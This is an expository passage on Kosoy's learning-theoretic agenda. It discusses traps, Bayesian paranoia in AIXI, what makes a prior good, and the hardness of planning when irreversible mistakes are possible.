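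This view has considerable merit. A guarantee for a class of environments is of little use if our world isn't in that class, as the commenter suspected. An agent with a good prior may avoid a trap because of what it knows about that particular trap, even if nobody can prove it would do so in other worlds.

Kosoy's main objection was "Bayesian paranoia", meaning that the agent that never lifts its arm may be maximising expected value under its prior. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable policy, there is a prior over all computable environments under which AIXI follows that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above some minimum. The prior makes AIXI believe that any departure from the policy probably leads to hell.

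This result shows that maximising expected value is not enough, but it doesn't refute the commenter, who wanted a good prior rather than just any prior. The dispute is then about what makes a prior good. Kosoy expected evolution to supply one that is a compressed version of physics, or at least of the patterns in physics that a creature with limited computing power can use. It should be simple, or evolution would be unlikely to find it. It should also give the true environment a high probability and be approximately learnable.

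The last requirement is necessary because accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions. If a prior gives the true environment a probability of one in 1,000, the agent's predictions will lose only about ten bits over its whole life, compared with those of an agent that knew the truth. At the two-button panel, the loss is a single bit, but the agent needs that bit to choose a button and receives it only after pressing one.

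Kosoy also thought that success across many environments needs an explanation. Humans evolved to gather berries and run away from lions, yet they are reasonably good at writing software and designing rockets. This would be surprising if their prior just happened to suit the ancestral environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes it as a hint that intelligent agents have some underlying guarantee that covers many environments. The evidence is only suggestive, because the ancestral and modern environments obey the same physical laws. A prior that suited those laws would do well in both, even if it failed in universes with different laws.

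Computation is a further problem for the commenter's approach. If there are no traps, an agent can use a shortcut such as Thompson sampling, in which it acts on one hypothesis at a time, and correct its mistakes later. If there are traps, any step may be a mistake it can't correct, so it may have to compare whole plans before it acts. With only two choices at each of 100 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ possible plans.

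In 2018 Kosoy suspected that this difficulty was unavoidable but had no proof. The 2023 agenda states that when there are traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard with only a handful of deterministic hypotheses. A good prior therefore does not yet give agents a usable way to choose a policy.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and some priors may be much easier to plan with. The agenda also proposes looking for policies that achieve a guaranteed share of the possible improvement over a simple policy $\pi_0$:

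$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)}{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_0)}$$

Here $V$ is the expected value under the prior and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If the simple policy earns 0.2, the best one earns 1, and a feasible one earns 0.6, the feasible policy achieves half of the possible improvement over the simple one. It is an open question what share of that improvement an efficient algorithm can guarantee when there are traps. An answer would help both sides, since the commenter's agent also has to turn its prior into actions.
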